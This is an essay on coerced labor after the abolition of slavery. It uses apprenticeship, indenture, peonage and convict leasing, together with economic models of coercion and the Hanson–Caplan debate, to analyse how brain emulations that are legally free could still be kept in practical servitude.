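# Coerced labor after the abolition of slavery, and how legally free brain emulations could be kept unfree

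## What abolition changed, what replaced slavery, and what an emulated worker is

The British Parliament ended slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, and the United States ended it in 1865. In both places former owners soon found other ways to make freed people work for them: compulsory apprenticeship, labor contracts that a worker could go to jail for breaking, laws against vagrancy, debts that workers could never pay off, and the hiring of convicts. Where freed people left the plantations, planters brought in Asian workers under indenture contracts, which tied a migrant to one employer for a fixed number of years.

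A brain emulation would be software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to think and work as that person would. Whoever paid to make one might treat it as property, and a legislature might later decide that it is not property. The former owner could still hold the emulation's data, operate the computers it needs to keep running, and write its contracts. No one has emulated a human brain, so the history of coerced labor after abolition can only suggest where such a law would be likely to fail.

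### What abolition ended and what it left alone

Abolition took away owners' property rights in people, including the rights to sell them, mortgage them, leave them in a will and claim their children. Freed people could marry, own goods and, at least in principle, work for any employer who offered them wages.

Abolition ended the right to own people, but much of the owners' power had come from other sources, which it left in place. Planters kept most of the land, including the ground under freed people's houses and gardens. They or their allies dominated the colonial assemblies, and only white voters chose the Southern legislatures of 1865. Magistrates came from the same circles, as did the merchants and landlords who gave credit for food and seed.

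The workers freed in 1834 also did not enter a modern labor market. In *Dependence, Servility, and Coerced Labor in Time and Space*, the historians Eltis and Engerman place slavery at one end of a continuum and free labor at the other, with indenture, convict labor, debt peonage and serfdom in between. They date free labor, meaning work under contracts enforced only by civil law, to the nineteenth century at the earliest. As late as 1875, English law treated a worker who broke a contract much as it treated a thief. When officials in London objected to a harsh labor code in the West Indies after emancipation, its defenders could answer that it was adapted from Britain's Master and Servant Act. A law that gives freed people the same rights as other workers therefore still leaves them open to any coercion that the law allows against those workers.

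The main events and systems, in order, are these:

- 1833: Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act, which freed about 800,000 people, most of them in the Caribbean, with effect from August 1834, and granted their owners £20 million in compensation.
- 1834–1838: Apprenticeship obliged most of the freed to go on working for their former owners, largely without wages.
- 1834–1917: Recruiters sent more than a million Indians to Mauritius, the Caribbean and other colonies under indenture, usually for five years.
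- 1847–1874: Recruiters shipped more than 200,000 Chinese workers to Cuba and Peru on longer indentures, many of them by fraud or kidnapping.
- 1865: The Thirteenth Amendment ended slavery and involuntary servitude throughout the United States, "except as a punishment for crime".
- 1865–1866: Southern legislatures passed the Black Codes, which pushed freed people into yearly labor contracts and punished those without work as vagrants.
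- Late 1860s–1928: Southern states leased convicts, most of them Black, to mines, railroads and plantations, until Alabama became the last state to stop.
- 1867–1940s: Congress outlawed peonage, meaning forced work to pay off a debt, in 1867, but Southern employers went on holding workers for debt well into the twentieth century.

In the South, debt bondage and convict leasing overlapped. A farmhand in the 1880s who left while still in debt risked arrest, and a conviction could put him in a leased labor gang.

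### What an emulation would be

A brain emulation is usually defined by how it produces its outputs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs by any means, and an emulation if it produces them by running the same internal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if someone asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

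To build a brain emulation, researchers would record the activity of a living brain, then fix the brain chemically, slice it, image the slices, trace every neuron and its connections, and fit a computer model to the resulting data. Slicing destroys the brain, so the biological original would be dead and the emulation would begin as a file in somebody's possession.

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Hanson (2016) gives the fullest account of how such workers, whom he calls "ems", might live. Anyone with blank hardware and the file could start another copy with the same memories and habits as the first, and the two would diverge from that moment. An employer could train one worker and then run thousands of copies of it. To pause an emulation, the host (whoever runs the hardware) would save its state and stop computing. The emulation would not notice the pause until it checked the date after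 being restarted. Deleting one running copy would lose whatever that copy had learned since the last save. This might be very little, since Hanson estimates that it would be practical to archive a copy every five minutes of the emulation's own time. Erasing every saved state as well would end that mind permanently.

An emulation's speed depends on how much hardware its host supplies. Hanson expects cost to rise roughly in proportion to speed, from a millionth of human speed to a million times it. At a thousand times human speed, an emulation would live through almost three years in a calendar day, so any law or contract that sets a term of service would have to specify whether it runs in calendar time or in the time the emulation experiences. He also expects most of the work to be done by short-lived copies, made at the start of a working day and ended or retired by its close, and thinks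 emulations would regard such an ending as forgetting an afternoon, not as dying. That may be true of an emulation that chose the arrangement, but it is much less comforting if an owner chose it. Hanson himself thinks most emulations would fear that someone might steal their files to enslave and torture them.

Lawyers can only reason from ordinary property and contract law about what powers an emulation's owner would have. The owner of the data could copy, edit, sell or erase the mind. The owner of the hardware could decide whether it ran, how fast, and whom it could contact. Under contract, the same firm might also be the emulation's employer, landlord and lender, and might forbid it to work for anyone else. A statute declaring that no one may own an emulation would void the sale of a running mind, but it might not cover an old backup on the former owner's disks, from which the firm could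 start another worker. The statute would also leave the servers and contracts in the same hands, much as abolition did with land and credit.

The kind of legal status also matters. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that courts and legislatures now classify AI systems as objects wherever they have ruled on the question. The paper distinguishes two kinds of legal person. The law creates corporations as persons and can dissolve them, but it merely recognizes human beings as persons. This recognition, which the paper calls legal identity, automatically brings the right to life, due process and freedom from slavery. The paper discusses AI systems in general, but the distinction has practical consequences for emulations. An emulation that gained its freedom by becoming a corporation could sue and hold property while its former owner held all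 the shares.

### Where the research stands in late 2026

The most complete results concern fruit flies. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* presents the first finished wiring map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the brain and nerve cord. Google, a partner in the work, publicized the map in September 2026 in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). The map covers more than 166,000 neurons, and programmers quickly got models built from it to play video games, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*.

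The closest thing to a working brain built from a wiring map is the virtual fly in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The company joined an existing model of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections to a simulated body, passing signals between the two every 15 milliseconds. The fly found food by taste, stopped to clean dust off itself, and ate. Eon Systems acknowledges that the model has almost no learning, no hormones and no changing internal states such as hunger, and that what the fly sees barely affects what it does. A handful of neurons steer the body, while separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The virtual fly falls well short of the minimum that Zanichelli and colleagues set for an emulation of any animal, which includes connections that grow and change with experience.

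Human brains are much further off. The largest piece mapped at the level of single connections is about one cubic millimeter of cortex, and researchers have fully checked 104 neurons out of some 16,000 cells in it. Zanichelli and colleagues give this piece as 0.00007 percent of the brain in their text and 0.000001 percent in a table. The larger figure fits a brain of more than a million cubic millimeters. Images of a whole human brain would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. No method can record every neuron of any animal at once. Fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation.

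Until recently, cost was the most obvious obstacle. *Building Brains on a Computer*, by Schons, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for the images and $7–21 billion for people to correct the computer's tracing. AI has since sharply reduced the correction work. Zanichelli and colleagues now estimate that, for a cubic millimeter of brain, correction costs about as much as imaging.

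The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says a human emulation is "likely a few decades away". Such forecasts assume a pace of research that AI may change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers could compress a century of technical progress into a decade, with the largest gains in work done on computers and smaller ones where experiments are slow. Emulation requires both kinds of work, so faster tracing and modeling seem likely, but people would still have to slice and image the tissue.

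News reports sometimes fail to distinguish emulations from other brain models. In November 2026 Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the human brain, an AI model that researchers will train on about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Such scans cannot pick out single neurons, so the result will be a simulation in the sense above and will not contain anyone's mind.

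### Free in law, unfree in fact

Nominal freedom means being legally free but unable in practice to refuse work or leave an employer. Most of the legal terms for distinguishing it from actual freedom come from three treaties.

The Slavery Convention of 1926 defines slavery as the status or condition of a person over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". The Forced Labour Convention of 1930 defines forced labor by how the work is obtained, not by ownership. Labor is forced if someone exacts it "under the menace of any penalty" and the worker has not volunteered. Losing a right or privilege can count as a penalty. The convention exempts military service, ordinary civic duties, emergency work and small communal tasks. It also exempts convict labor if a court has convicted the worker, a public authority supervises the work, and the worker is not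 hired out to private parties.

The Supplementary Convention of 1956 covers practices similar to slavery, including debt bondage, serfdom, forced marriage and the handing over of children for their labor. In debt bondage, a debtor pledges personal services as security for a debt, and either the fair value of the work does not go toward the debt or the length and nature of the work are not limited and defined. A serf is a tenant who is bound by law, custom or agreement to live and work on another person's land and is not free to change that status. Under the treaty, people in any of these positions are of "servile status". No treaty defines servitude itself, but the European Court of Human Rights has interpreted it as an obligation to provide one's services under coercion.

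The Court gave that reading in *Siliadin v. France* (2005), which shows that the same treatment can meet some of the tests and fail others. Siwa-Akofa Siliadin came to Paris from Togo at fifteen, on the understanding that she would do housework until she had paid off her air ticket. The woman who brought her passed her on to a couple, who had her clean and look after children for about fifteen hours a day, seven days a week, for several years without pay. She did not have her passport or any right to be in France, and she feared arrest if she left. The Court found forced labor and servitude, but not slavery, because the couple had never exercised a genuine right of legal ownership over her. The agreement over the ticket also looks like debt bondage under the 1956 definition, since no one had fixed how long she must work or counted her work toward the fare.

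Other judges read the 1926 test more widely. In 2008 the High Court of Australia restored the slavery convictions of a Melbourne brothel owner who had held women to debts of about A$45,000 each, although nobody in Australia can legally own a person. The two readings could also classify an emulation's situation differently. Suppose that no one may sell the emulation, but its host holds the only copy of its data, forbids it to work for others and will suspend it if it stops working. A court might call that slavery under the Australian approach, but would more likely call it forced labor under the European one, in which case a statute that banned only ownership might not cover it.

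Wide definitions also cause problems. Eltis and Engerman note that Kevin Bales's count of 27 million slaves in the late twentieth century seems to cover many kinds of dependency, and that by a similar standard most working people of the mid-eighteenth century were unfree. A drafter who wants courts to convict will need a narrower definition than "dependent on an employer", which describes many people whom nobody regards as slaves.

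### Who has drawn on this history

Hanson considers the enslavement of emulations possible but mostly unprofitable, a point on which he and the economist Bryan Caplan have disagreed. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, describes how Andrew Katz and Ugo Pagallo, lawyers who write about AI, took up the *peculium*, a fund that let a Roman slave do business without being a legal person, as a model for AI systems that trade on their own account. Chesterman thinks the analogy with slavery is a weak foundation for such rules. He also warns that likening machines to enslaved people may trivialize what human rights achieved, and that it ignores the difference between feeling and seeming to feel. The objection about feeling applies less to an emulation, which would run the dynamics of an actual human brain, although whether it would feel anything remains an open question.

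Few writers, if any, have compared emulations with apprenticeship, the Black Codes, indenture, peonage or convict leasing. Chesterman discusses slavery and emancipation but not what followed, and concludes that the circle of legal personality widens slowly but "rarely shrinks". This describes legal status in the American South after 1865 well enough, since freed people remained persons in law, but thousands of them nevertheless worked in leased convict gangs.

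## When an owner gains by coercing a free worker

Employers rarely break a law unless they gain from it. Economists have mostly studied when it is profitable to coerce serfs and slaves, but the quantities they use would also apply to an emulation: the value of its work, the wage a free emulation would ask for, and the costs of running and controlling it.

### The gap between wages and subsistence

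The economist Domar gave the best-known answer in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970). He drew it from Russian history, as he explains in an earlier version, *The Causes of Slavery* (1969). Russian peasants were free to move before 1550, and a hundred years later they were serfs, although land had become more plentiful. Moscow was fighting long wars and paid its soldiers by granting them estates. Its conquests along the Volga opened up better soil, and peasants left the center to farm it. An estate without peasants produced no income, so landowners competed hard for those who remained. Under pressure from the soldiers, the government gradually took away the peasants' right to leave.

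Domar explains this with a simple model. Suppose good land is free and a family needs little else to start a farm. Nobody will then work for less than they could earn on their own farm, and a landowner who pays that much has nothing left over. Giving the landowners title to all the land changes little, because they still bid against each other for workers until wages equal nearly everything the workers produce. The bidding stops only when the state forbids workers to move. A landowner can then keep whatever a worker produces above subsistence. Domar concludes that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work cannot all exist together, though any two can.

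He also asked when an owner would free workers voluntarily. Free workers may produce more, because they are better motivated, but they cost more as well. The owner gains by freeing them only if

P_f − P_s > W_f − W_s

where P_f and P_s are what a free worker and a slave produce, W_f is the free worker's wage, and W_s is the cost of keeping a slave, including extra supervision. As a country without technical progress fills up with people, competition for jobs pushes W_f down toward subsistence and the right-hand side shrinks. Owning people becomes pointless, and slaves, in Domar's words, "become free provided they stay poor".

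Hanson applies the same reasoning to emulations, using the example of one that costs $10 a year to run when the market wage is $100. Coercion could then yield up to $90 a year, less the cost of control. Even if the emulation did half as much work under coercion as it would in freedom, the owner would still have $40 to cover guards, secrecy and the risk of prosecution. If the wage were $10.10, coercion could yield at most ten cents a year. Almost any monitoring cost, or a one percent fall in output, would wipe that out.

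Hanson expects wages near the lower figure, because employers could keep adding copies until the wage barely covered the hardware. Domar thought breeding slaves stayed profitable partly because people can have only so many children, which kept slaves scarce where land was abundant. Copying would remove that limit for emulations, unless one firm held the only files with some valuable skill.

### Hanson's case against a minimum wage

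Hanson concludes that low wages would protect emulations from enslavement. His Overcoming Bias post *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* addresses two common fears, that emulations might be enslaved and that they might earn barely enough to exist. He argues that the usual remedies for low pay, a minimum wage or a limit on copying, would each make enslavement more likely. If the law held wages at $100 while an emulation cost $10 to run, many people would be tempted to copy one against its will onto a secret computer and torture it into working. To prevent this, inspectors might have to check every object that could hold a computer. Hanson thinks it safer to let wages fall until the temptation goes away. He told Gizmodo much the same, and added that places with a minimum wage might lose business to places without one.

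The argument is most convincing where no willing worker could do the job for less. A minimum wage usually applies to jobs that many people would do for less, so a dishonest employer could underpay a willing copy more easily than use torture. Hanson describes something similar in the Gizmodo interview, where he expects business people to evade the law with hidden copies of themselves. Underpayment could still lead to captivity, because a copy on an illegal server might report its employer, which gives the employer a reason to cut it off from the outside world. Lawmakers who wanted a minimum wage could reduce that danger by guaranteeing hosting to any copy that reported an illegal employer.

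Low wages also protect emulations less than the ten-cent gap suggests, because an owner can gain more than the worker's wages. Domar explicitly left out the longer hours that an owner can force a slave to work. *The Economic Geography of American Slavery* (Allen, Chen and Naidu, 2025) includes them in a model of the American economy in 1860. In the model, slaveholders assign people to the work that profits the owner most, make them work more than they would choose to, and take the proceeds.

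An emulation that rested for a third of its running time would still need hardware during that third. If it earned $10.10, an owner who made it work the whole time could raise its output to about $15, assuming it did not tire. Competition might already have removed most of this rest, since Hanson expects short-lived copies, which would start each day rested, to do most of the work. But if free emulations had kept some leisure, coercion could be profitable even if wages were very low.

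Relying on poverty to protect emulations from being owned has another problem, which is that a very poor emulation could not easily afford to stop working. If it had ten cents left each year after expenses, it would have to save for a hundred years to pay for one year without work. Its employer might have no reason to own it, but could still dictate almost any terms.

### What force does to a wage bargain

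Domar compares slavery with freedom and has little to say about the cases in between. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, model an employer who has to get a worker's agreement but can make refusal painful. This is closer to the position of people who are free in law. The model has four steps:

1. The employer invests in force. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this "guns", but it covers anything that makes refusal worse, including guards, the confiscation of identity papers and courts that side with employers.
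2. The employer offers a contract, with a payment if the work succeeds and a possible punishment if it fails.
3. The worker accepts or refuses. A worker who refuses gets ū − g, where ū is the value of the outside option and g is the harm the employer can do before the worker gets away.
4. A worker who accepts chooses how hard to work. More effort makes success more likely.

The employer's offer therefore has to be worth only ū − g to the worker. If the worker's best alternative is worth $100 a year (ū) and the employer can impose a loss worth $60 on a worker who leaves (g), the worker will accept any job worth at least $40 after allowing for the effort. The threat alone makes the worker willing to accept less, so the employer may never have to hurt anyone.

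How much force is worth buying depends on how much effort the employer wants. Each extra dollar of threatened harm takes a dollar off the payment for success. The employer makes that payment only when the work succeeds, so if this happens nine times in ten, the dollar of harm saves ninety cents on average. If the work succeeds three times in ten, it saves thirty cents. The employer keeps adding force until the next unit costs as much as it saves:

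ηχ′(g) = a

Here a is the probability of success, χ(g) describes how the cost of force rises with the amount used, and η stands for how expensive law and technology make force. Employers therefore use more force when they want more effort or when the work is more valuable, so a coerced worker in this model is better off with an unproductive employer.

In the model, employers use less force on workers with better alternatives, even though those workers are the most likely to leave. Such workers cost more to motivate, so the employer settles for less effort. The work then succeeds less often, so the employer pays for success less often and gains less by using force to cut the payment. A better outside option therefore helps workers both directly and by reducing the force used on them, even if they never leave. The West Indian colonies offer a test, since freed people could find land of their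 own far more easily in some than in others.

Coercion raises effort in the model but always reduces the combined welfare of employer and worker. The worker loses the full amount g, while the employer saves g only when the work succeeds and must also pay for the force. High output on a slave plantation is therefore not evidence that slavery was efficient.

Other employers matter too, because a worker who escapes may end up with one who is just as coercive. Acemoglu and Wolitzky write the outside option as

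ū = ũ − [γ/(1 − γ)]G

where ũ is what the worker could earn from an employer who does not use force, γ is the chance of landing with one who does, and G is the average amount of force in use. If γ is one half, each unit of average force lowers the outside option by one unit. If γ is nine tenths, it lowers it by nine. The first few hosts that took in any emulation on decent terms would therefore do a great deal of good, including for emulations that stayed where they were.

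The model assumes that workers have no wealth, that employers do not compete to attract them, and that force gets steadily more expensive as the employer uses more of it. The last assumption may be wrong for emulations. A host that held the only copy of an emulation's data could make leaving almost worthless by refusing to release the file, which would cost the host nothing. The emulation might then be unable to take even a very good outside option.

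### Why scarce labor pushes both ways

Domar's hypothesis fits Russia better than England. The Black Death made labor scarce in England after 1348, but serfdom, which was already in decline, did not return. Domar admitted that his hypothesis was of little use here and suggested that the landowners were too divided to get what they wanted from the government.

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a scarcity of workers has two opposite effects on coercion. It reduces output and raises prices, which makes effort more valuable, so employers coerce more. It also raises wages in the free sector, which improves workers' outside option and reduces coercion. The net result depends on which effect is larger. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that western European peasants gained from scarcity because they could go to the towns. In eastern Europe, towns were fewer and weaker, and western buyers wanted the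 region's crops, so scarcity led to more serfdom.

The best quantitative test is Klein and Ogilvie's *Was Domar Right?*, which covers 11,349 Bohemian serf villages in 1757. They found that, on net, lords coerced more where there was more land for each worker. The effect was much larger once they counted animal labor, and weaker where land was more abundant. Bohemian lords already had the legal power to coerce, so the result is better evidence of when people use such power than of how they get it. This makes it more relevant to emulations, since hosts would have power over them from the start.

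Labor scarcity can lead to coercion even when workers are legally free. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite research by Naidu and Yuchtman on nineteenth-century Britain, where employers could have workers prosecuted for breaking a contract. The effects of changes in labor demand there were consistent with the idea that higher demand increases coercion.

The same shortage could therefore help some emulations and hurt others. Suppose demand for emulated surgeons suddenly doubled. If the surgeons could move between hosts, hospitals would bid for them and their position would improve. If a single firm controlled all the surgeons' files, the price of surgery would rise while the surgeons' alternatives stayed as bad as before, so the firm would have more reason to coerce them.

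### Coercion where workers are plentiful

India is harder for Domar's theory to explain. It is densely populated, and by his reasoning wages near subsistence should have made coercion pointless, yet employers there have held large numbers of people in bonded labor. Domar allowed that serfdom might outlive its original cause because owners valued prestige or found serfs more reliable than hired workers. That could explain why an old custom faded slowly, but not why employers would keep creating new bonds.

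The economist Suresh Naidu, one of the three who modeled the economy of 1860, offered an explanation in 2020. Because free workers can quit and employers have to motivate them, hiring one more can cost considerably more than the wage, even where labor is plentiful.

Suppose a firm employs 100 workers at $20 each and has to offer $20.50 to attract one more. If it pays everyone the same, its wage bill rises from $2,000 to $2,070.50, so the extra worker costs it $70.50. A coerced worker who cost $10 to keep and $20 to control would cost $30 in total, which is more than the average free worker but far less than the next one. The threat of dismissal also motivates only workers who would be worse off elsewhere, so an employer who relies on it has to pay more than other employers do. An employer who can stop workers from leaving avoids both costs.

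How far this applies to emulations depends on who controls copying. If a firm could copy a willing worker at the going wage, it could expand without raising everyone's pay, and the first part of Naidu's argument would largely not apply. The second part still would, since a free copy could quit or do the minimum. If each new copy instead needed the original's permission, an original in demand could insist on higher pay, and the firm would be in the same position as the employer with 100 workers.

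Acemoglu and Wolitzky give another reason why abundant labor can encourage coercion. Employers who have to set up guards or prisons before they find workers are more likely to profit from the investment where workers are easy to find. Acemoglu and Wolitzky connect this with earlier research showing that European colonizers were more likely to set up coercive labor systems in densely populated places. An emulation's owner could make enough copies to use any amount of coercive capacity.

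### Caplan and Hanson on whether emulations would be slaves

Hanson and Caplan argued about this on their blogs in the summer of 2016. Caplan began with a critical review of *The Age of Em* on Econlib (2016). He asked why anyone would copy lively, independent people when they could copy humble workaholics who never complained, and why owners would not use pain and the fear of death to make emulations work.

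Hanson replied in the Overcoming Bias post *Caplan on Age of Em* that he had never ruled out slavery, but saw no good reason to expect it for most emulations. He argued that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical work, while emulations would be more like the few hundred most productive people alive, who don't do their best work under torture.

Caplan answered in a second post on Econlib (2016) that research on motivation deals almost entirely with workers who can quit. He thinks terror works on workers who can't, even for complex tasks, and gives the example of Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built a bomb quickly under threat of death. In his view, slave owners offered rewards mainly because they did not know how much each slave could do. An owner who sets the quota too high punishes people who are already doing their best, and one who killed everyone below the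 ninetieth percentile would lose nine tenths of the workforce.

Caplan argued in July that copying would solve that problem. An owner could run a few dozen copies of the same emulation, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, and hold every other copy to the standard they reached. He concluded that a large majority of emulations would probably be "effectively slaves". This does not trouble him, because he doubts that emulations would be conscious.

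Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *The Future of Slavery* summarizes the economics of slavery. Owners closely controlled slaves and often inflicted pain on them in jobs like rowing galleys, mining silver and picking cotton. They gave slaves in more complex jobs some discretion and let them keep part of what they earned, and some eventually bought their freedom. Under the loosest arrangements, a worker might owe a sum of money and otherwise live much as other people did. Hanson thinks most emulations would do complex work, for which full control is inefficient. He also thinks that owning them would add little to the looser arrangements, and writes that "debt should be good enough".

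Caplan has little evidence that terror makes workers productive. The nuclear scientists also had prestige, privileges and a patriotic cause, so their success does not show what fear contributed. He concedes that labor in Soviet and Nazi camps was usually unproductive. His explanation, that the camps existed mainly to crush enemies, may be right, but it leaves the scientists as his only example.

His point about information is better, though it works only for tasks that an owner can set repeatedly and score reliably. Peter McCluskey raised this in a comment on Caplan's post. A human owner who checked a fast emulation once a day would see it about once every three or four years of its own time, which McCluskey compares to supervising sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. The owner could use equally fast supervisors, but they would probably be emulations too, and someone would have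 to supervise them. Test copies might also guess what the test was for and, because they start out identical, could all decide to hold back effort without communicating.

Hanson's evidence that complex work needs rewards counts against control by pain alone, but employers can combine rewards with force. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the employer still pays a coerced worker for success, but force lets the employer pay less. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also note that coerced workers have often earned nearly as much as free ones.

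Some of Hanson's history is wrong, too. He put slaves at about ten percent of the population of the American South. The economist Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, pointed out that the figure was at least 25 percent in Tennessee and as high as 57 percent in South Carolina. Hanson had also wondered whether owners kept slaves instead of turning them into debtors because credit markets worked badly. Hansen replied that the credit markets for buying slaves were well developed. Those markets lent to slaveholders and not to slaves, so his reply does not settle the question, but it does lend weight to the explanation Hanson thought more plausible, that full control was especially productive on plantations.

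The rarity of slavery in the past would be a poor guide to how common it would be among emulations. Most slaves were captives of war, and raising a child to working age usually took too long to be worthwhile for an owner. Hanson acknowledges that a single enslaved emulation could supply copies for a whole sector of the economy.

Caplan and Hanson also used the word "slave" differently. Caplan means anyone who cannot quit, whatever their legal status. Hanson mostly means someone under an owner's full control, although he grants that workers come closer to slavery the harder it is for them to change jobs. Caplan would call an emulation working off a debt it could never repay a slave, while Hanson would call it a debtor. Southern landlords and merchants used debts of this kind to keep many legally free people working for them, so Hanson's conclusion that debt would be good enough for owners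 is not very reassuring.

### Breaking one worker and copying the result

Caplan makes his most troubling argument in a later Econlib post. Owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers", who made them docile so that they needed less torture and watching. A breaker had to start again with each person, but an emulation's owner could break one worker, save it in that state and start every later copy from the saved file. A reader of Hanson's summary on Overcoming Bias pointed out that the cost of breaking the worker would be divided among all the copies.

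The table shows what that would mean if breaking one emulation cost $1 million and running each copy cost $10 a year. It assumes that a free worker's output is worth exactly its wage, as in a competitive market. The last column leaves out all other costs of control.

| Free wage per year | Most that coercion can yield per copy | Fall in output that wipes this out | Copies needed to recover $1 million in a year |
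|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $90 | 90% | about 11,100 |
| $20 | $10 | 50% | 100,000 |
| $10.10 | $0.10 | about 1% | 10 million |

Ten million copies would not be many in Hanson's scenario, which Caplan describes as having trillions of emulations. Low wages would therefore do little to protect a worker from an owner whose only large expense was breaking that worker. But copying spreads only one-time costs. If breaking made the worker one percent less productive, every copy would be too, and at a wage of $10.10 this loss alone would use up the gain. Guarding and hiding the servers would also add some cost for each copy.

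Hanson thinks the damage to output would be substantial. In the Overcoming Bias post *My Caplan Turing Test*, he argues that docility would matter as much as Caplan says only if rebellions were frequent and expensive. Docile people are also poorly suited to work that needs creativity or initiative. Either way, he says, slaves would be at a large disadvantage to free workers.

This argument is reasonable for managers and inventors, but much weaker for work that a copy can finish in a day and a program can check. The owner could start a fresh copy every morning and end it every night, so that no copy had time to recover its nerve or plan anything. The owner could also try different methods of breaking on different copies and keep whichever version worked best.

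Even so, an owner would coerce an emulation only if no willing one had the same skill. It would usually be cheaper to find someone who agreed to the work before being scanned and copy that person, although that agreement would also raise questions about consent.

### Where the motive would be strongest

Owners would have the strongest motive to coerce emulations where free ones cost much more to employ than to run. This could happen if few people had the skill, the law limited copying, or an employer had to raise everyone's pay to hire one more worker. A minimum wage would have the same effect where it was hard to secretly hire willing copies for less. The emulation would also have to do the work well under coercion, which is more likely for short tasks with results that are easy to check. Emulated clerks who processed claims at high wages would be at much greater risk than emulated executives,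 whose employers would depend on judgment that they could not easily measure.

If many emulations had the same skill and could move freely between hosts, their wages would be close to their running costs, and most owners would gain little by coercing them. The exceptions would be owners who could force them to work much longer hours, or spread the cost of control over an enormous number of copies without making the work worse.

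The effect of a fine also depends on how many copies the owner coerces. A $1 million fine would barely deter an owner who made $40 a year from each of a million coerced copies, because it would come to only $1 a copy. A fine for each copy, set well above the yearly gain and adjusted for the chance of getting caught, would remove the motive however many copies the owner ran.

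## Limiting a transition period and policing it: British apprenticeship, 1834 to 1838

In 1833 the British Parliament chose to free enslaved people in stages, through apprenticeship, rather than on a single day. It wanted sugar production to continue, and planters had warned that freed people would leave for plots of their own. Ministers also presented apprenticeship as training for wage labor. Antigua and Bermuda skipped it and freed everyone on 1 August 1834. In the other West Indian colonies apprenticeship was to last up to six years, but it ended after four.

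Owners of emulations would have similar reasons to ask for a delay. They would have contracts to fulfill and money tied up in hardware, and they could argue that emulations needed time to find other hosts.

### What the Act settled and what it left to the colonies

Under the *Slavery Abolition Act 1833*, as published in the Irish Statute Book, children who were under six on 1 August 1834 and all children born later were free at once. Everyone else on the register of slaves became an "apprenticed labourer" without signing anything, and owed work to whoever had owned them the day before. The former owner could sell the right to their work or leave it in a will, provided this did not separate a family.

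The Act divided apprentices by the work they had done as slaves. The Jamaican numbers in the table come from Griffith-Hughes's *A Mighty Experiment* (2003), a study of apprenticeship on the island.

| | Field and sugar workers ("praedial") | Others, such as house servants |
|---|---|---|
| Latest end of term | 1 August 1840 | 1 August 1838 |
| Limit on unpaid work | 45 hours a week | None in the Act |
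| Number in Jamaica | 218,669 | 37,144 |

Field workers who grew their own food, as most did in Jamaica, could take the time for it out of the 45 hours. Jamaica set this time at 4½ hours, which left 40½ for the former owner. Outside the 45 hours, apprentices could work for wages, for the same planter or anyone else. They could also buy out the rest of their term at an appraised price, even if the planter objected.

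Several clauses were meant to prevent obvious abuses. An owner could class someone aged twelve or over as a field worker only if that person had done such work for the whole year before the Act. A colony could punish an apprentice with up to fifteen extra hours of labor a week, but it could not lengthen the apprenticeship. The one exception was that workers who stayed away on purpose could be required to make up the missing time at any point in the next seven years. Planters had to keep supplying the food, clothing, lodging and medical care that the colony's law had required them to give slaves.

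The planter-dominated colonial assemblies decided most of the rest. They wrote the rules for classifying workers, appraising them, counting their hours and punishing "indolence" and "insolence". London could strike down a colonial law that contradicted the Act, and it withheld compensation from each colony's owners until the colony had passed its own law. These powers gave apprentices little protection where the Act was vague. Cazzola's legal history of the period, *There Is in the Great Big Law Too Much Bad Little Law*, describes how Jamaica, Barbados and St. Vincent let planters demand continuous service in an "emergency" that the law did not define. Some colonies also made it a crime for three or more apprentices to bargain together. John Colthurst, a magistrate in Barbados and St. Vincent, thought most of the assemblies were treating the Act as "waste paper".

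### Magistrates who depended on planters

Under slavery, owners and overseers had ordered floggings themselves. The Act gave the power to punish apprentices to special magistrates, usually called stipendiary magistrates because the government paid them a salary. Only they could judge disputes between apprentices and employers. They could sentence men to up to fifty lashes, and could send men or women to prison or the treadmill, a large turning cylinder with steps that prisoners had to keep climbing. No court could order a woman to be whipped.

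There were far too few magistrates. Griffith-Hughes reports that the Colonial Office planned for 80, had 49 in place on the first day and eventually decided it needed 132. Jamaica began with 28 and ended with 63, which meant about 9,100 apprentices per magistrate at the start and about 4,100 at the end, excluding young children and the aged. Trinidad had two on the first day. One was too ill to work, and the other died six weeks later.

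A magistrate in Jamaica had to visit every estate with forty or more apprentices once a fortnight, answer complaints within twenty-four hours, hold a weekly court, inspect prisons and sit on appraisals. The salary was £300 a year, about what a junior clerk earned in a Kingston trading house. The Colonial Office later added £150 for a house and horses, but the job required at least four horses, which cost about £200. Of the 119 men who served in Jamaica, 27 died and ten resigned because of illness. Many magistrates relied on planters for meals and a bed as they rode around their districts.

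Planters could also put pressure on magistrates. A magistrate named Walsh reported in 1837 that masters in his district thought a petition was enough to get an uncooperative magistrate dismissed. They told the workers so, and the workers concluded that the magistrates were afraid of the masters. That October a Jamaican grand jury formally declared one magistrate a "general nuisance" for encouraging workhouse prisoners to complain about their food.

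How often apprentices were punished could depend heavily on the magistrate. Sturge and Harvey write in *The West Indies in 1837* that the governor of Jamaica dismissed two magistrates, Samuel Lloyd and a Captain Brownson, for having iron collars riveted onto apprentices and leaving this out of their reports. Each had been reporting about 150 punishments a month, many of them floggings. In their first month, their successors reported 19 and 14, none of them floggings. Planters gave Brownson a farewell dinner and collected £240 for Lloyd at a single meeting.

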